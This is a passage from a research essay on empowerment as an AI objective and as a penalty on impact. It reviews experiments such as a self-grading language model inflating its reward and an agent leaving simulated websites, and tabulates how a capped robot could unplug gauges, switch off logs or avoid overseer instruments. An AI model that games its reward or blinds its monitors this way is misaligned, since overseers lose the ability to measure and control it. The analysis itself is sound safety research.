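The agents also protected themselves without being told to. When a stream of lava divided the world, the climbing agent usually placed a block over the stream and crossed to the larger side. In another test, where lava gradually spread over the ground, the agent built an island, dug a covered cave or stopped the flow with a dam and trench. It survived all of the roughly 50 trials. A dead agent can't change its location, so its empowerment is zero, and any action that leads to death gets a low score.

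These experiments varied the agent's body and surroundings but not its sensor. Salge and colleagues suggest that sensing the number of blocks next to the agent could lead it to build other kinds of structure. The flying agent had no reason to preserve its blocks when its score depended only on location. If it had sensed the number of blocks beside it, it might have kept them, since destroying them would reduce the number of arrangements it could make later.

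### Angle as the only sensor

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, the matrix C selects which parts of an agent's future state count toward its empowerment. In both of the paper's experiments, C selects a single angle. In one experiment, two agents each control a pendulum by twisting its hinge, and an elastic tendon joins the pendulums' tips. Each agent maximizes its empowerment over the angle of its own pendulum.

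When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing its pendulum upright and hold it there, and the tendon then kept the weaker agent from doing the same. When their strengths were similar, both could swing their pendulums upright. When one agent maximized the other's empowerment instead of its own, the other could swing its pendulum upright in many cases where it was too weak to do so alone.

The stronger agent restrained its weaker neighbour as a by-product of controlling its own pendulum. This physical influence did not count toward its score, because its sensor registered only its own angle. An overseer who looked only at that score could not tell whether the agent was blocking its neighbour or was simply upright.

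The other experiment simulates a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading. Without empowerment maximization, the whole flock soon moves in one direction, and each agent loses most of its control over its own heading. When each agent maximizes its empowerment over its heading, the flock splits into two streams moving in opposite directions.

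The researchers contrast this with an earlier model in which each agent keeps open as many different future views of its neighbours as possible. Agents in that model stay together and align. The researchers suggest that the choice of sensor matters, which is plausible, but the earlier model also used different actions and a different planning method. They didn't repeat a run with another choice of C in either of their own experiments, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the sensor.

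### A switch with many settings

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that an agent seeking empowerment could get stuck on a switch with many settings, because such a switch is easy to operate and responds immediately and predictably. Belikov compares this to computer games, which can hold a player's attention for the same reasons. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, and it comes from a research agenda that proposes experiments on the problem.

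An agent that can turn a dial to any of 1,000 settings in one step gets almost 10 bits of empowerment from the dial. On an open grid, an agent with four possible moves gets 2 bits in one step and 6.92 bits in ten. An agent whose empowerment score includes the dial therefore has a strong reason to stay within reach of it, even if the dial affects nothing else.

Whether the agent would keep turning the dial depends on which kind of empowerment it maximizes. Belikov's proposed reward is effective empowerment, which is based on the actions the agent takes, so the agent gets more reward by using many settings. An agent that maximizes potential empowerment only needs to be able to turn the dial, so it could stand beside the dial without touching it.

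Belikov also describes a robot with a notebook. At each step the robot writes one of K symbols, and at the end the notebook shows the whole sequence. Over k steps this gives up to k log₂ K bits, which the robot achieves by writing symbols at random. With eight symbols and ten steps, the maximum is 30 bits, the same as the valve robot gets from an echo screen that shows its last ten commands. A notebook is an ordinary object, so an agent may find an echo in its surroundings without altering its sensors.

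Two agents can provide each other with signals to control. If one replies predictably to every message, the other controls the replies and gains empowerment from the exchange, whatever the messages are about.

Belikov doubts that changing the agent can solve the problem and proposes limits in the environment instead. If every action used energy, and the agent lost control of its movements when its energy ran low, it would have to leave the switch from time to time to recharge. Such limits would interrupt the behaviour, but the agent would still have a reason to return to the switch.

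The ant that barely moved is the nearest experimental parallel to Belikov's switch. Its joints could serve as a switch with many settings that it always carried with it. The parallel is imperfect because part of the ant's score may have come from classifier errors, which a real switch would not involve. Ji and colleagues' solution of counting only the ball would also remove the switch's attraction, provided the designers know in advance which variables to leave out.

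### A tile that rewrites the reward

An older demonstration let an agent interfere with measurement. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents a program that runs simplified versions of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. In most of the demonstrations, an agent searches a small maze for a dispenser, a tile that gives rewards.

For the wireheading demonstration, Aslanides added a tile that the agent can step on to modify its sensors, so that every later observation reports a reward of about 10¹⁶, far more than the dispenser could provide. The agent first searched for the dispenser. It planned six steps ahead, and when the tile came within that range, it stopped searching and went straight to the tile. Every action then earned the same reward, so the agent had no reason to do anything useful.

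Aslanides's demonstration is a working version of the situation that Ring and Orseau described with their delusion box. Aslanides presented it as an illustration and gave no statistics, and the result follows almost directly from the definition of a reward maximizer. But it does show the effect of limited planning, since the agent behaved as its designer intended until the tile was six steps away.

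A tile that let an empowerment maximizer choose the reported reward at every step would attract it, but this tile would not, because it fixes the reward reading at one value.

Aslanides also tested agents on a signal they could not control. The maze contained a dispenser that gave rewards at random, three times in four on average. Two of the agents sought observations that were hard to predict. Once they found the dispenser, they stayed there, because nothing else in the maze was unpredictable. Over 50 runs of 200 steps, they explored about 66% of the maze on average. An agent that sought information about the maze explored 77%, though results varied widely between runs.

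The random payments would not hold an empowerment maximizer there, because it can't control them.

### Language models that grade themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* reports a larger test with learning systems. The researchers trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. They measured a summary's accuracy by its overlap with a reference summary. Over 500 rounds, training made each model more likely to produce responses that earned high rewards.

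The researchers compared three conditions. In the control, the model did the task and its reward was its true score. In the "honest" condition, it also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade had no effect on its reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between them shows the effect of giving the model control over its reward.

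When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, where the grade was not the reward, its accuracy was about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it was not. The model was therefore overconfident even without control over its reward, and having that control added about 0.37 to the inflation.

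On film reviews, grade inflation was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. In the honest condition, it was near zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic. The researchers suggest that ambiguous tasks such as summarizing make the certain reward from a high grade more attractive. The maximum grade of 1 may explain part of the difference more simply, since a model with an accuracy of 0.05 has far more room to inflate its grades than one that is usually right.

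Llama mostly abandoned the tasks once it could set its own reward, but Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. A model that controls the measured signal therefore does not necessarily stop doing the task. The study covers only two small models and one simple way of manipulating a score, so its numbers are a poor guide to how larger models would behave.

### From rewards to empowerment

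Like the valve robot in front of its echo screen, a model that sets its own reward directly controls a signal that is supposed to measure something else. The self-grading study shows that ordinary training can lead a system to use such control without being told to, and that the system need not be an idealized planner like AIXI. This makes it more plausible that a trained empowerment maximizer would also exploit a signal it could set directly.

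A model that maximizes its grade settles on a grade near 1. An empowerment maximizer would have no reason to prefer high grades, but it would have a reason to keep the choice of grades available. If it can write any grade from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, it has 101 choices, which can contribute up to 6.66 bits of empowerment.

Disconnecting the grade from the reward, the study's main remedy, reduced inflation considerably, but for the same reason it would not reduce the grade's contribution to empowerment. The model writes a grade in both conditions, so if the grade is one of the readings counted, it contributes 6.66 bits in both. To remove that contribution, the designers would have to stop counting the grade.

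### The missing experiment

A limited search of preprints found no experiment in which an empowerment maximizer could alter its own sensors. The existing studies each had only part of this setup. In the sensor-breeding experiment, an outside search program changed the sensors. Ji and colleagues trained agents to seek empowerment through fixed sensors. Aslanides let an agent alter its sensors but had it maximize reward rather than empowerment.

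An experiment could combine these parts in the ant's arena. Suppose the ant's score depends only on its readings of the ball's two coordinates, and a pedal on the floor replaces those readings with two numbers that the ant sets by moving its legs. The ball still rolls as before, and the experimenters record its true position separately. If the ant left the ball for the pedal, and its score rose while its control over the ball fell, that would be direct evidence of tampering.

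The experiment would need a comparison run in which the classifier always receives the ball's true position, whatever the ant does to the pedal. If the ant used the pedal only when doing so changed the score, it would be responding to the altered readings rather than to something else about that part of the arena. The experimenters could also record what Csaky calls interface empowerment, the agent's influence over the conditions in the world that determine what its sensors can detect.

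A negative result would be harder to interpret, because an ant that never used the pedal might have no reason to use it or might not have learned what it does. The experimenters could distinguish these explanations by first giving some ants practice with the pedal, then seeing whether they return to it.

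## What goes wrong when a low score is taken as proof of low influence

An agent that maximizes empowerment seeks influence, so a designer who fears an AI system's influence might have it keep its empowerment low. The idea goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which discusses it among several ways to stop an agent from damaging its surroundings while it pursues a task. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot whose owners would prefer that it stay away from delicate electronics while carrying water, even if it has no plans to clean anything nearby. A penalty for damage would apply only after a spill, whereas a penalty on empowerment should apply as soon as the robot could cause one.

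With such a penalty, the agent maximizes

task reward − λ × empowerment,

where λ is the price of each bit. A strict cap instead forbids any situation in which the score exceeds a limit. Amodei and colleagues compare an agent locked in a small room, which has low empowerment, with one that has the key and can soon affect the world outside.

They define empowerment over the future state of the world, with no sensor in the formula, and immediately say that the idea "as written would not quite work". Researchers have continued to pursue the aim despite the objections. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) lists "power aversion" as a research area and suggests that other AI models could predict how much power a task requires before an agent starts it. More recent work often measures something else. *SysAdmin* (2026) counts how often language models grab resources or evade oversight while running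 a simulated computer system, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) has the AI system increase people's power.

### One switch and a million houses

The first objection concerns an agent with a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses. The agent can press it or not, and a choice between two actions can't convey more than 1 bit, so the button adds at most 1 bit to the score.

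A complete view of the world would not raise the score. The houses all lose power together, so an observer who checks all million of them learns no more than one who checks a single house. The spoiled food and traffic accidents that follow add no information either, because they depend on the same choice.

As Amodei and colleagues explain, empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls the world more than how much it changes it. An agent that can switch two desk lamps separately has four possible outcomes, or 2 bits of empowerment. An agent with a single switch that cuts power to a million houses has two possible outcomes, or 1 bit. A cap of 1.5 bits would therefore forbid control of the lamps but allow the blackout. If the agent could set a separate switch for each house, all at once, its score would be a million bits, although the worst outcome would be the same.

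The score is even lower when control is unreliable. Suppose the button causes a blackout only one time in a hundred, and blackouts never happen otherwise. Its capacity is then about 0.005 bits, yet each press cuts power to 10,000 houses on average.

### A bystander with a notebook

In the second objection, a bystander writes down everything the agent does. Every action sequence leaves a different page of notes, so the agent's empowerment reaches the maximum even if its actions have no other effect. A valve robot with its wheels and valve disconnected would score 9 bits over three steps, while a working robot with no note-taker would score 5.

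The notebook raises world-state empowerment because it is part of the world, but it would not affect the sensor-based score of a robot that senses only its position. A fuller view of the world therefore makes this problem worse, so better sensors cannot solve it.

The objection implies that the penalty could give a robot a reason to escape monitoring, which Amodei and colleagues don't mention. Operators commonly log what their AI systems do, and a log is a notebook. If the log counts as part of the world, a working valve robot can lower its three-step score from 9 bits to 5 by switching the log off.

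### Using up an option

Amodei and colleagues add that an agent penalized for high empowerment might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. Empowerment counts the options an agent still has, so a harmful action can lower the score.

The valve robot could do something similar by starting an unstoppable timer that opens the valve tomorrow. Once the timer is running, the robot's later actions make no difference to the valve, so its one-step world-state empowerment falls from 3 bits to 2, even though starting the timer will flood the valley.

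*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* makes the general point that an agent can evade a penalty on its potential actions by restricting what it can do later. Its examples use a different penalty, which depends on how quickly an agent could reach a red button. An agent that disables its own ability to turn can walk past the button without incurring the penalty. It can also build a second robot that it doesn't control and let that robot do the work.

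Penalizing a loss of empowerment would discourage the agent from smashing the vase, but *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes that the score stays the same if the agent destroys one possible outcome and makes another possible, because the number of outcomes doesn't change. For example, an agent might receive no penalty for replacing the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, even though this destroys the vase.

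### Passing a 2-bit cap with the valve still working

All these problems can arise even when the score covers the whole world state, and a cap on sensor-based empowerment creates others. Suppose an overseer caps one-step empowerment at 2 bits. A valve robot with only a position sensor scores 2 bits and passes. The same robot with a perfect valve gauge scores 3 bits and fails, although it can do no more than the first.

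The robot with the gauge can get under the cap in several ways:

| Change to the robot | Sensor-based empowerment (bits) | World-state empowerment (bits) | Can it still flood the valley? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 3.00 | Yes |
| Lock the valve shut for good | 2.00 | 2.00 | No |
| Unplug the gauge | 2.00 | 3.00 | Yes |
| Delay the gauge's signal by one step | 2.00 | 3.00 | Yes |
| Fit a loose cover that blocks both sensors half the time, at random | 1.50 | 3.00 | Yes |
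| Cover both sensors | 0 | 3.00 | Yes |

Only locking the valve makes the valley safer. The delay lowers the score because the gauge still shows the valve's position before the robot acted when the overseer's one-step horizon ends. If the cap were slightly looser, at 2.5 bits, a gauge that is wrong 11% of the time would be enough to get under it.

### Why a penalty favours blindness

Locking the valve and unplugging the gauge each lower the score by 1 bit, so each reduces the robot's penalty by λ. The robot will choose whichever loses it less task reward. If its work sometimes requires an open valve, and it can operate the valve without looking at the gauge, it will unplug the gauge and leave the valve unlocked. It would lock the valve only if the gauge were more useful to its work.

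Amodei and colleagues describe similar behaviour in their discussion of reward hacking, where an agent exploits a flaw in how its reward is defined. A cleaning robot rewarded for an office free of messes might disable its vision so that it doesn't find any. A robot that can't see at all will clean badly, so the need to do its job limits how much of its vision it will disable. But it can do its job without sensors that register only side effects, so this limit doesn't protect them, and they are the sensors an overseer most needs.

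An empowerment maximizer has the opposite incentive. Unplugging the gauge would lower its score by a bit, so it has reason to keep its sensors working and to add more. If it tampers with them, it will do so to raise its score, for example with an echo screen.

A low score is better evidence of low influence when the agent is trying to raise its score than when it is penalized for a high one. A maximizer that scores 1 bit had a reason to find more control and didn't manage to. A penalized agent might score 1 bit because it has little influence or because it has stopped sensing its influence. Adding the penalty may therefore make low scores a poor guide to low influence, even if they were a good one before.

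### Estimates that come out too low

In large worlds nobody can compute empowerment exactly, and several common methods underestimate it. Salge and colleagues used one of these, random sampling, in their block world. They show that its estimate on average approaches the true value from below, and does so slowly if some outcomes are rare. One of their test cases has ten outcomes, one that occurs 91% of the time and nine that occur 1% of the time each. The true value is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. By their formula, ten samples include about 1.9 of the outcomes on average, which gives roughly 0.9 bits, and a hundred samples include about 6.7, which gives 2.7 bits. A small sample is therefore likely to miss a disaster that requires an unusual sequence of actions.

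In theory, the skill-based method of Ji and colleagues also gives a lower bound, but classifier errors may have made the twitching ant's score too high.

Open-loop scores leave out what an agent could do by reacting. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the closed-loop capacity over everything that happens within the horizon is at least as large as the open-loop capacity to the final state. Suppose a door opens if the agent enters the right digit, which a screen shows just before the agent has to enter it. If the agent fixes its actions in advance, it has to guess and succeeds one time in ten, so its empowerment over the door is about 0.055 bits. If it can read the screen first, its empowerment is 1 bit.

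For a maximizer, an underestimate may mean a missed opportunity. Under a cap, it can let a dangerous agent pass.

### Giving the overseer separate instruments

An overseer could ignore the agent's sensors and compute the score with separate instruments. With its own gauge on the valve, the overseer gets 3 bits whether or not the robot has unplugged its gauge, so the robot gains nothing by unplugging it. The overseer can also place instruments where people would get hurt, and choose a horizon long enough for slow effects to appear.

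The overseer's reading is still only a reading, though. If O stands for it, the chain is

A → R → O,

and by the data-processing inequality, the overseer's score can't exceed the world-state value. If the overseer has a gauge on the flood valve but none on the gas main next to it, the robot's control of the gas main goes uncounted. Coarse instruments also miss things. A water gauge marked only in whole metres may show no change when the valley is under 40 centimetres of water.

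A penalty on this score gives the agent a reason to exploit these gaps. If one site has a gauge on its valve and another doesn't, the robot scores 3 bits at the first and 2 at the second, so the penalty favors working at the second. The robot also has a reason to tamper with the overseer's gauge if it can reach it. A robot that avoids the overseer's instruments is in one respect worse than one that blinds itself, because it can still see what it is doing.

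If the overseer adds instruments everywhere, they may also record the agent's own commands. Every agent then gets the maximum score, and the overseer can no longer use the score to tell a dangerous agent from a harmless one. The overseer therefore has to decide which parts of the world matter.

The calculation also requires a model of what each action would do, including actions the agent has never taken. Besides objective and subjective empowerment, Wilson and colleagues describe true empowerment, which covers only what the agent can actually do. An overseer who can't determine what the agent can do should include too many possible actions rather than too few, because omitting an action can hide an ability, while including extra ones can't lower the capacity.

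*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes an outside measurement of this kind. A program estimates an agent's effective empowerment from text records of its actions and observations. In one test, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in to an online shop's administration panel. GPT-4o, given a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True mutual information is never negative, so the negative score reflects approximation error.) The program detected the gain in access without being programmed to look for logins, so the method could be useful for monitoring.

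A low score from this program would be much weaker evidence. Effective empowerment depends on what the agent does, so an agent that has the password but doesn't use it during the recorded runs would not show the jump. Song and colleagues also note that the measure doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions.

Their scores could also be too high. In a customer-service test where every model nearly always failed, the smaller models scored higher because they made up many invalid commands and got different error messages. Like the bystander's notebook, the error messages varied with the agent's actions without giving it useful control.

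In another test, one model, Qwen, left the simulated websites for real ones in 40% of its runs. The researchers consider the resulting high score inflated, because the visits had nothing to do with the task. But an overseer who wanted to limit the agent's influence would want to know about those visits.

### What a low reading can certify

Suppose the overseer cares about one thing, V, such as whether the valley floods. If the overseer's reading always reveals V, the agent's influence on V can't exceed the measured capacity C. If the reading leaves some doubt, the limit is

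influence on V ≤ C + H(V|O),

where H(V|O) is the greatest uncertainty about V that can remain after the reading, whatever the agent does. A valve gauge that is wrong 10% of the time gives C = 0.53 bits and leaves up to 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The sum is 1 bit, so this reading can't rule out complete control of the valve.

A low score applies only to the starting state and horizon used in the calculation. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) objects to penalizing empowerment because it can change abruptly with the choice of horizon, which is arbitrary. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where the score depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never settles on one value as the horizon grows.

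They also compare two situations with the same score at every horizon. The agent can make an early choice and a later one independently in one situation but not in the other. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that scoring the whole run of states instead of the last one could distinguish them. But no score for one stretch of time covers what the agent might do afterwards. An agent limited to 1 bit per step could still make a thousand independent yes-or-no choices in a thousand steps.

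A small enough capacity also limits how much the agent can change the probability of any event the instruments register. Suppose two courses of action give an event probabilities that differ by δ. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, an agent that chooses between them with a coin toss conveys at least δ²/(2 ln 2) bits. The capacity is at least that large, so

δ ≤ √(2 ln 2 × C) ≈ 1.18 √C.

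At 0.01 bits of empowerment, the agent can change the probability of an event by at most 12 percentage points. Above about 0.72 bits, the formula gives no limit. An agent that stays under a 2-bit cap may therefore completely control whether any particular event happens.

To turn this into a limit on harm, the overseer must also know how bad the worst outcome could be. A change of 12 percentage points in the chance of a blackout amounts to about one house on average if the switch serves ten houses, and about 120,000 if it serves a million. A score in bits doesn't include the number of houses. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Victoria Krakovna said that a useful measure of impact probably can't be neutral about values. In one example from the interview, an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, and whether that matters depends on what people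 want the water for.

A score of exactly zero means that nothing the agent does changes the probability of any reading. If the instruments reveal everything that matters, the agent can't cause even a rare disaster within the horizon, and the overseer can conclude this without knowing what the worst outcome would be. But a covered camera also gives a score of zero, so the overseer must check the instruments before relying on the score.

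## Ways to repair the measure and what each costs

At least five changes to empowerment would each remove some of these failures. They alter different parts of the formula

Eₙ(r) = max over p(a) of I(A; Sₙ | r).

One repair is to replace the sensor reading S with the state of the world, or with a few hand-picked variables. Another is to hold fixed the sensor map that produces S, or to compute the whole expression inside a model the agent has learned. The last is to count the goals the agent could reach instead of bits of influence.

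### Measuring influence on the state of the world

World-state empowerment puts the world state R in place of the reading:

max over p(a) of I(A; Rₙ | r).

This counts the flood valve whether or not the robot has a gauge, so a penalized robot no longer has a reason to unplug the gauge.

The drawback is that somebody other than the agent has to describe the world, including the parts that never reach the agent's sensors, and decide how finely to divide it. If the description records only whether the valve is open or shut, the valve contributes 1 bit. If it records the valve's angle to the nearest degree, and the robot can set any of 90 angles in one step, the valve contributes 6.49 bits.

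A fuller description also includes more things that the agent can control but nobody cares about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove how far this can distort the score. In their example, a person stands in a hub and wants to enter one of four rooms, but a robot assistant doesn't know which one. The hub also has a board of seven toggle switches that affect nothing else. The robot can either open the rooms and freeze the toggles, or free the toggles and lock the rooms, and it picks whichever option gives the person more empowerment over three steps.

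With the toggles free, the person can flip one of the seven toggles or leave them all alone at each step, which gives eight distinguishable actions. (Trying a locked door has the same result as waiting.) Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole runs of states, so three steps give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible runs, or 9 bits. With the rooms open, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or stay in the hub throughout. This gives only 13 runs, or about 3.70 bits, so the assistant locks the rooms.

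| What the assistant allows | Empowerment over the whole run (bits) | Empowerment over the last state (bits) | Can the person enter the room they want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping toggles | 9.00 | 6.00 | No |
| Entering rooms | 3.70 | 2.32 | Yes |

The standard formula counts only the last state, which lowers both figures but doesn't change which is larger. Three steps are enough to reach 64 of the board's 128 arrangements, while the person can end up in only five places.

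With N rooms, m toggles and T steps, the two scores over the whole run are

T log₂(m + 1) for the toggles and log₂(NT + 1) for the rooms.

The toggles score higher whenever there are at least N + 1 of them. Their score grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the rooms' score grows with the logarithm of that number, so the gap has no upper limit. After ten steps, the toggles score 30 bits and the rooms score 5.36 bits.

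Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that the person and the robot both see the full state, so poor sensing does not explain this result. The example is artificial and doesn't show how often real assistants would face such a choice, but it reveals a limit that no adjustment to the capacity formula can remove. A board with four toggles and a hub with four rooms each have five possible outcomes after one step, so both score log₂ 5 bits. The two channels are identical except for the names of their outcomes, so a measure can distinguish them only if someone adds information about which outcomes matter.

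### Choosing by hand which variables count

The simplest way to add that information is to list the variables that matter. If V stands for that part of the world state, the score becomes

max over p(a) of I(A; Vₙ | r).

Csaky points out that the capacity formula has the same form for any finite future variable. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* selects that variable with its matrix C.

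In the toggle example, V would be the person's location. The board then scores zero, because a person who can only flip toggles never leaves the hub. The open rooms still score 3.70 bits, because location alone distinguishes all 13 runs. The assistant therefore now opens the rooms.

Choosing by hand which variables to count is probably the most practical of the five repairs, since existing algorithms can use it unchanged, as Ji and colleagues did when they counted only the ball or the inventory. But if the person choosing forgets a variable, the score omits it, just as it would if the agent had no sensor for it. The designers of a simulation can at least read through the complete list of variables, but no such list exists for an AI system that sends messages and runs programs on the internet.

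Even with a well-chosen variable, the measure can count trivial control. An ant that can nudge the ball to any of a thousand positions a millimetre apart has almost 10 bits of empowerment over it, unless the designers add noise or set a coarser resolution. The score still doesn't reflect how much is at stake.

Whether this repair stops sensor tampering depends on where the values of V come from. A simulator can read the ball's position from its own memory, which the ant cannot access. A real robot would have to locate the ball with a camera, so V would again be a sensor reading, and the robot could raise its score by putting something more controllable in front of the lens.

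### Scoring the future with the present sensor map

Another repair addresses tampering directly. It divides the world state into the condition of the sensors, c, and everything else, w. For example, c includes where the camera points and whether it is covered. The sensor map is then p(s|w, c).

The standard formula uses the condition that the sensors will have in the future. Present-sensor scoring replaces it with c₀, their condition now:

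p(s|a) = Σ p(w′|a) p(s|w′, c₀),

where the sum runs over the conditions w′ that the rest of the world may be in afterwards. The next table shows what this does to the valve robot's three-step score.

| Change the robot considers | Standard score afterwards (bits) | Score with the present sensor map (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Turn the camera toward the echo screen | 9 | 5 |
| Cover the camera | 0 | 5 |
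| Add a camera over a canal that keeps a record of every valve setting | 7 | 5 |
| Move the echo screen in front of the camera | 9 | 9 |

With this change, the agent can no longer raise its score by turning the camera or lower it by covering the camera. An agent that maximizes the score therefore loses its reason to seek out sensor readings that only reflect its own actions, and an agent penalized for a high score loses its reason to block its own sensors.

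The canal camera shows the first drawback of present-sensor scoring, which removes the reward for refining sensors along with the reward for corrupting them. Csaky notes that an agent can gain control over its observations either by reaching more states of the world or by refining its sensors so that more differences show up in the readings. Under present-sensor scoring, neither cleaning a dirty lens nor letting a clean one get dirty directly changes the robot's score. The method also still leaves out influence that the robot can't sense, so the score of a robot with only a position sensor cannot include the valve.

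The last row shows a gap in the protection. Moving the screen changes what reaches the camera but not the camera itself, so the present sensor map registers all 512 images. The designers also have to decide which objects count as part of w. If they include a lens cover, putting it on reduces the score to zero again.

Updating c₀ at every step creates a further difficulty. If someone knocks the robot's camera toward the screen, the echo becomes its new standard, and from then on it scores 9 bits everywhere. A robot that expected its later choices to follow a different sensor map might also try to prevent the change, even if its engineers wanted it. The designers could avoid this by fixing c₀ when they deliver the robot, but would then have to revise it by hand each time they fitted a new sensor.

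### The parallel with judging plans by the current reward function

A closely related idea exists for agents that maximize reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call it current-RF (reward function) optimization in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and trace earlier versions back to 2007.

In practice a reward function is usually a program on a computer that the agent may be able to reach. Write R(Sₖ; Θₖ) for the reward at step k, where Sₖ is the state of the world and Θₖ is the program's settings at that step. A standard agent adds up these rewards over the future, so it can gain by changing the settings to more generous ones. An agent that uses the current reward function at time t adds up

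R(Sₖ; Θₜ)

instead. It predicts what the world will be like at each later step and judges it by the settings in force now.

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Suppose the agent can edit its reward function so that rocks count as diamonds. A standard agent could then make the edit, bring in a diamond and a rock, and receive 2 per step instead of the 1 it would get for the diamond alone. An agent that evaluates plans with its current reward function would value that plan at 1 − 1 = 0 per step, so it brings in only the diamond and has no use for the edit.

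*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a 2016 result by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter. Self-modification is harmless if the agent evaluates futures with its current utility function. A "hedonistic" agent, which evaluates each future with the utility function it will have in that future, is dangerous. An "ignorant" agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may modify itself. The standard empowerment maximizer resembles the hedonistic agent because it uses its future sensors.

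The parallel also explains why the echo screen still works in front of the camera. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input, the information it receives about the world. They discuss current-RF optimization as a remedy for function tampering and treat the delusion box as a case of input tampering. Holding the sensor map fixed likewise protects a function, but a screen in front of the lens corrupts that function's input.

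A limited search of preprints found no proposal of present-sensor scoring for empowerment. The figures in the table above follow from the definition, and no experiment shows how a learning agent would behave under it.

### Computing the score inside a learned model

To score a future in which its camera faces the wall, the robot has to predict what lies outside the camera's view. For that it needs a model of the world. Hibbard proposes basing an agent's utility on such a model from the start:

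u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z).

Here h is the agent's history of actions and observations, and the model q is the program that best explains that history, with a preference for short programs. Each z is a possible history of the hidden conditions inside the model, and u_q(h, z) is how good the world would be if z were true. The agent therefore values what it infers about the world and uses its observations only as evidence.

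Hibbard tests the idea on a world of three on/off variables. The agent observes two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly names the third. It can also switch on a delusion box, which lets it set both observations itself. The variables follow a fixed pattern, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the opposite value. Hibbard proves that an agent that has learned the correct model leaves the box off. Its model predicts that with the box on, it would miss the random changes and guess the third variable less reliably.

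The proof depends on the world's randomness. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent could stop observing once it had an accurate model, so it would have no reason to avoid the delusion box. He supports the proposal with two examples but gives no proof for a broad class of agents.

Hibbard's agent keeps watching because its utility depends on accurate guesses, which empowerment doesn't directly reward. How much of this protection carries over to empowerment depends on how one handles the agent's uncertainty. Suppose the valve robot thinks its handle is equally likely to work or to have come loose, which would leave the valve shut. Its one-step empowerment is 3 bits if the handle works and 2 bits if it doesn't. Hibbard's formula, applied literally, averages these to 2.5 bits. The robot expects the same average after checking the handle, so it gains nothing by checking.

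Alternatively, the robot can compute the capacity of a single channel that includes its uncertainty about the handle. The valve then contributes only 0.32 bits, for a total of 2.32, and checking the handle raises the expected score to 2.5. This gives the robot a direct reason to keep its sensors working, whereas under the averaging version it needs them only to reach places where it has more control.

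### When the learned model is wrong

A learned model can omit real influence. If the robot has no gauge and the water never affects any of its readings, a program that includes the valve is longer than one that doesn't and fits the history no better. Because Hibbard favors short programs, the agent ends up with the model without the valve. This repair therefore counts influence that the agent can infer from indirect evidence, as with the third variable in the example, but not influence that leaves no trace in its readings.

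The designers can supply some of the missing knowledge. Hibbard suggests writing the utility function as a set of specifications, such as descriptions of a particular person and that person's health. The agent then matches these specifications to structures in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps exploring to look for a match.

A model can also include influence that the agent doesn't have. Hibbard describes a case where random changes in one variable happen to coincide with a particular action, and the agent may conclude that the action causes them. In his example, this mistake would only make the agent's guesses worse, but an empowerment maximizer would count the imaginary control toward its score and might seek more of it. Longer training makes such coincidences less likely.

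Training may favor errors of this kind. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* warns that faults in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models and lead to wishful thinking. The danger seems greatest when the process that rewards high scores also shapes the model, because exaggerating the agent's control is one way to raise the score.

Even a perfect model would include trivial variables such as the echo screen and the toggle board, and the agent's control over them would count in full unless the specifications left them out.

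### Averaging over goals: POWER

The remaining repair replaces bits of influence with the ability to get what one wants. Turner and colleagues define a measure they call POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

The reward function R assigns a number to every state and is drawn at random from a distribution the researcher chooses. V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward an agent starting in state s could expect under that function, with later rewards discounted by a factor of γ per step. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, and E averages over the reward functions.

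If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a dead end has a POWER of 0.5. An agent that can move to any of k states and stay there has a POWER of k/(k + 1), which is the average of the largest of k random numbers. With two states that is 0.67, and with five it is 0.83.

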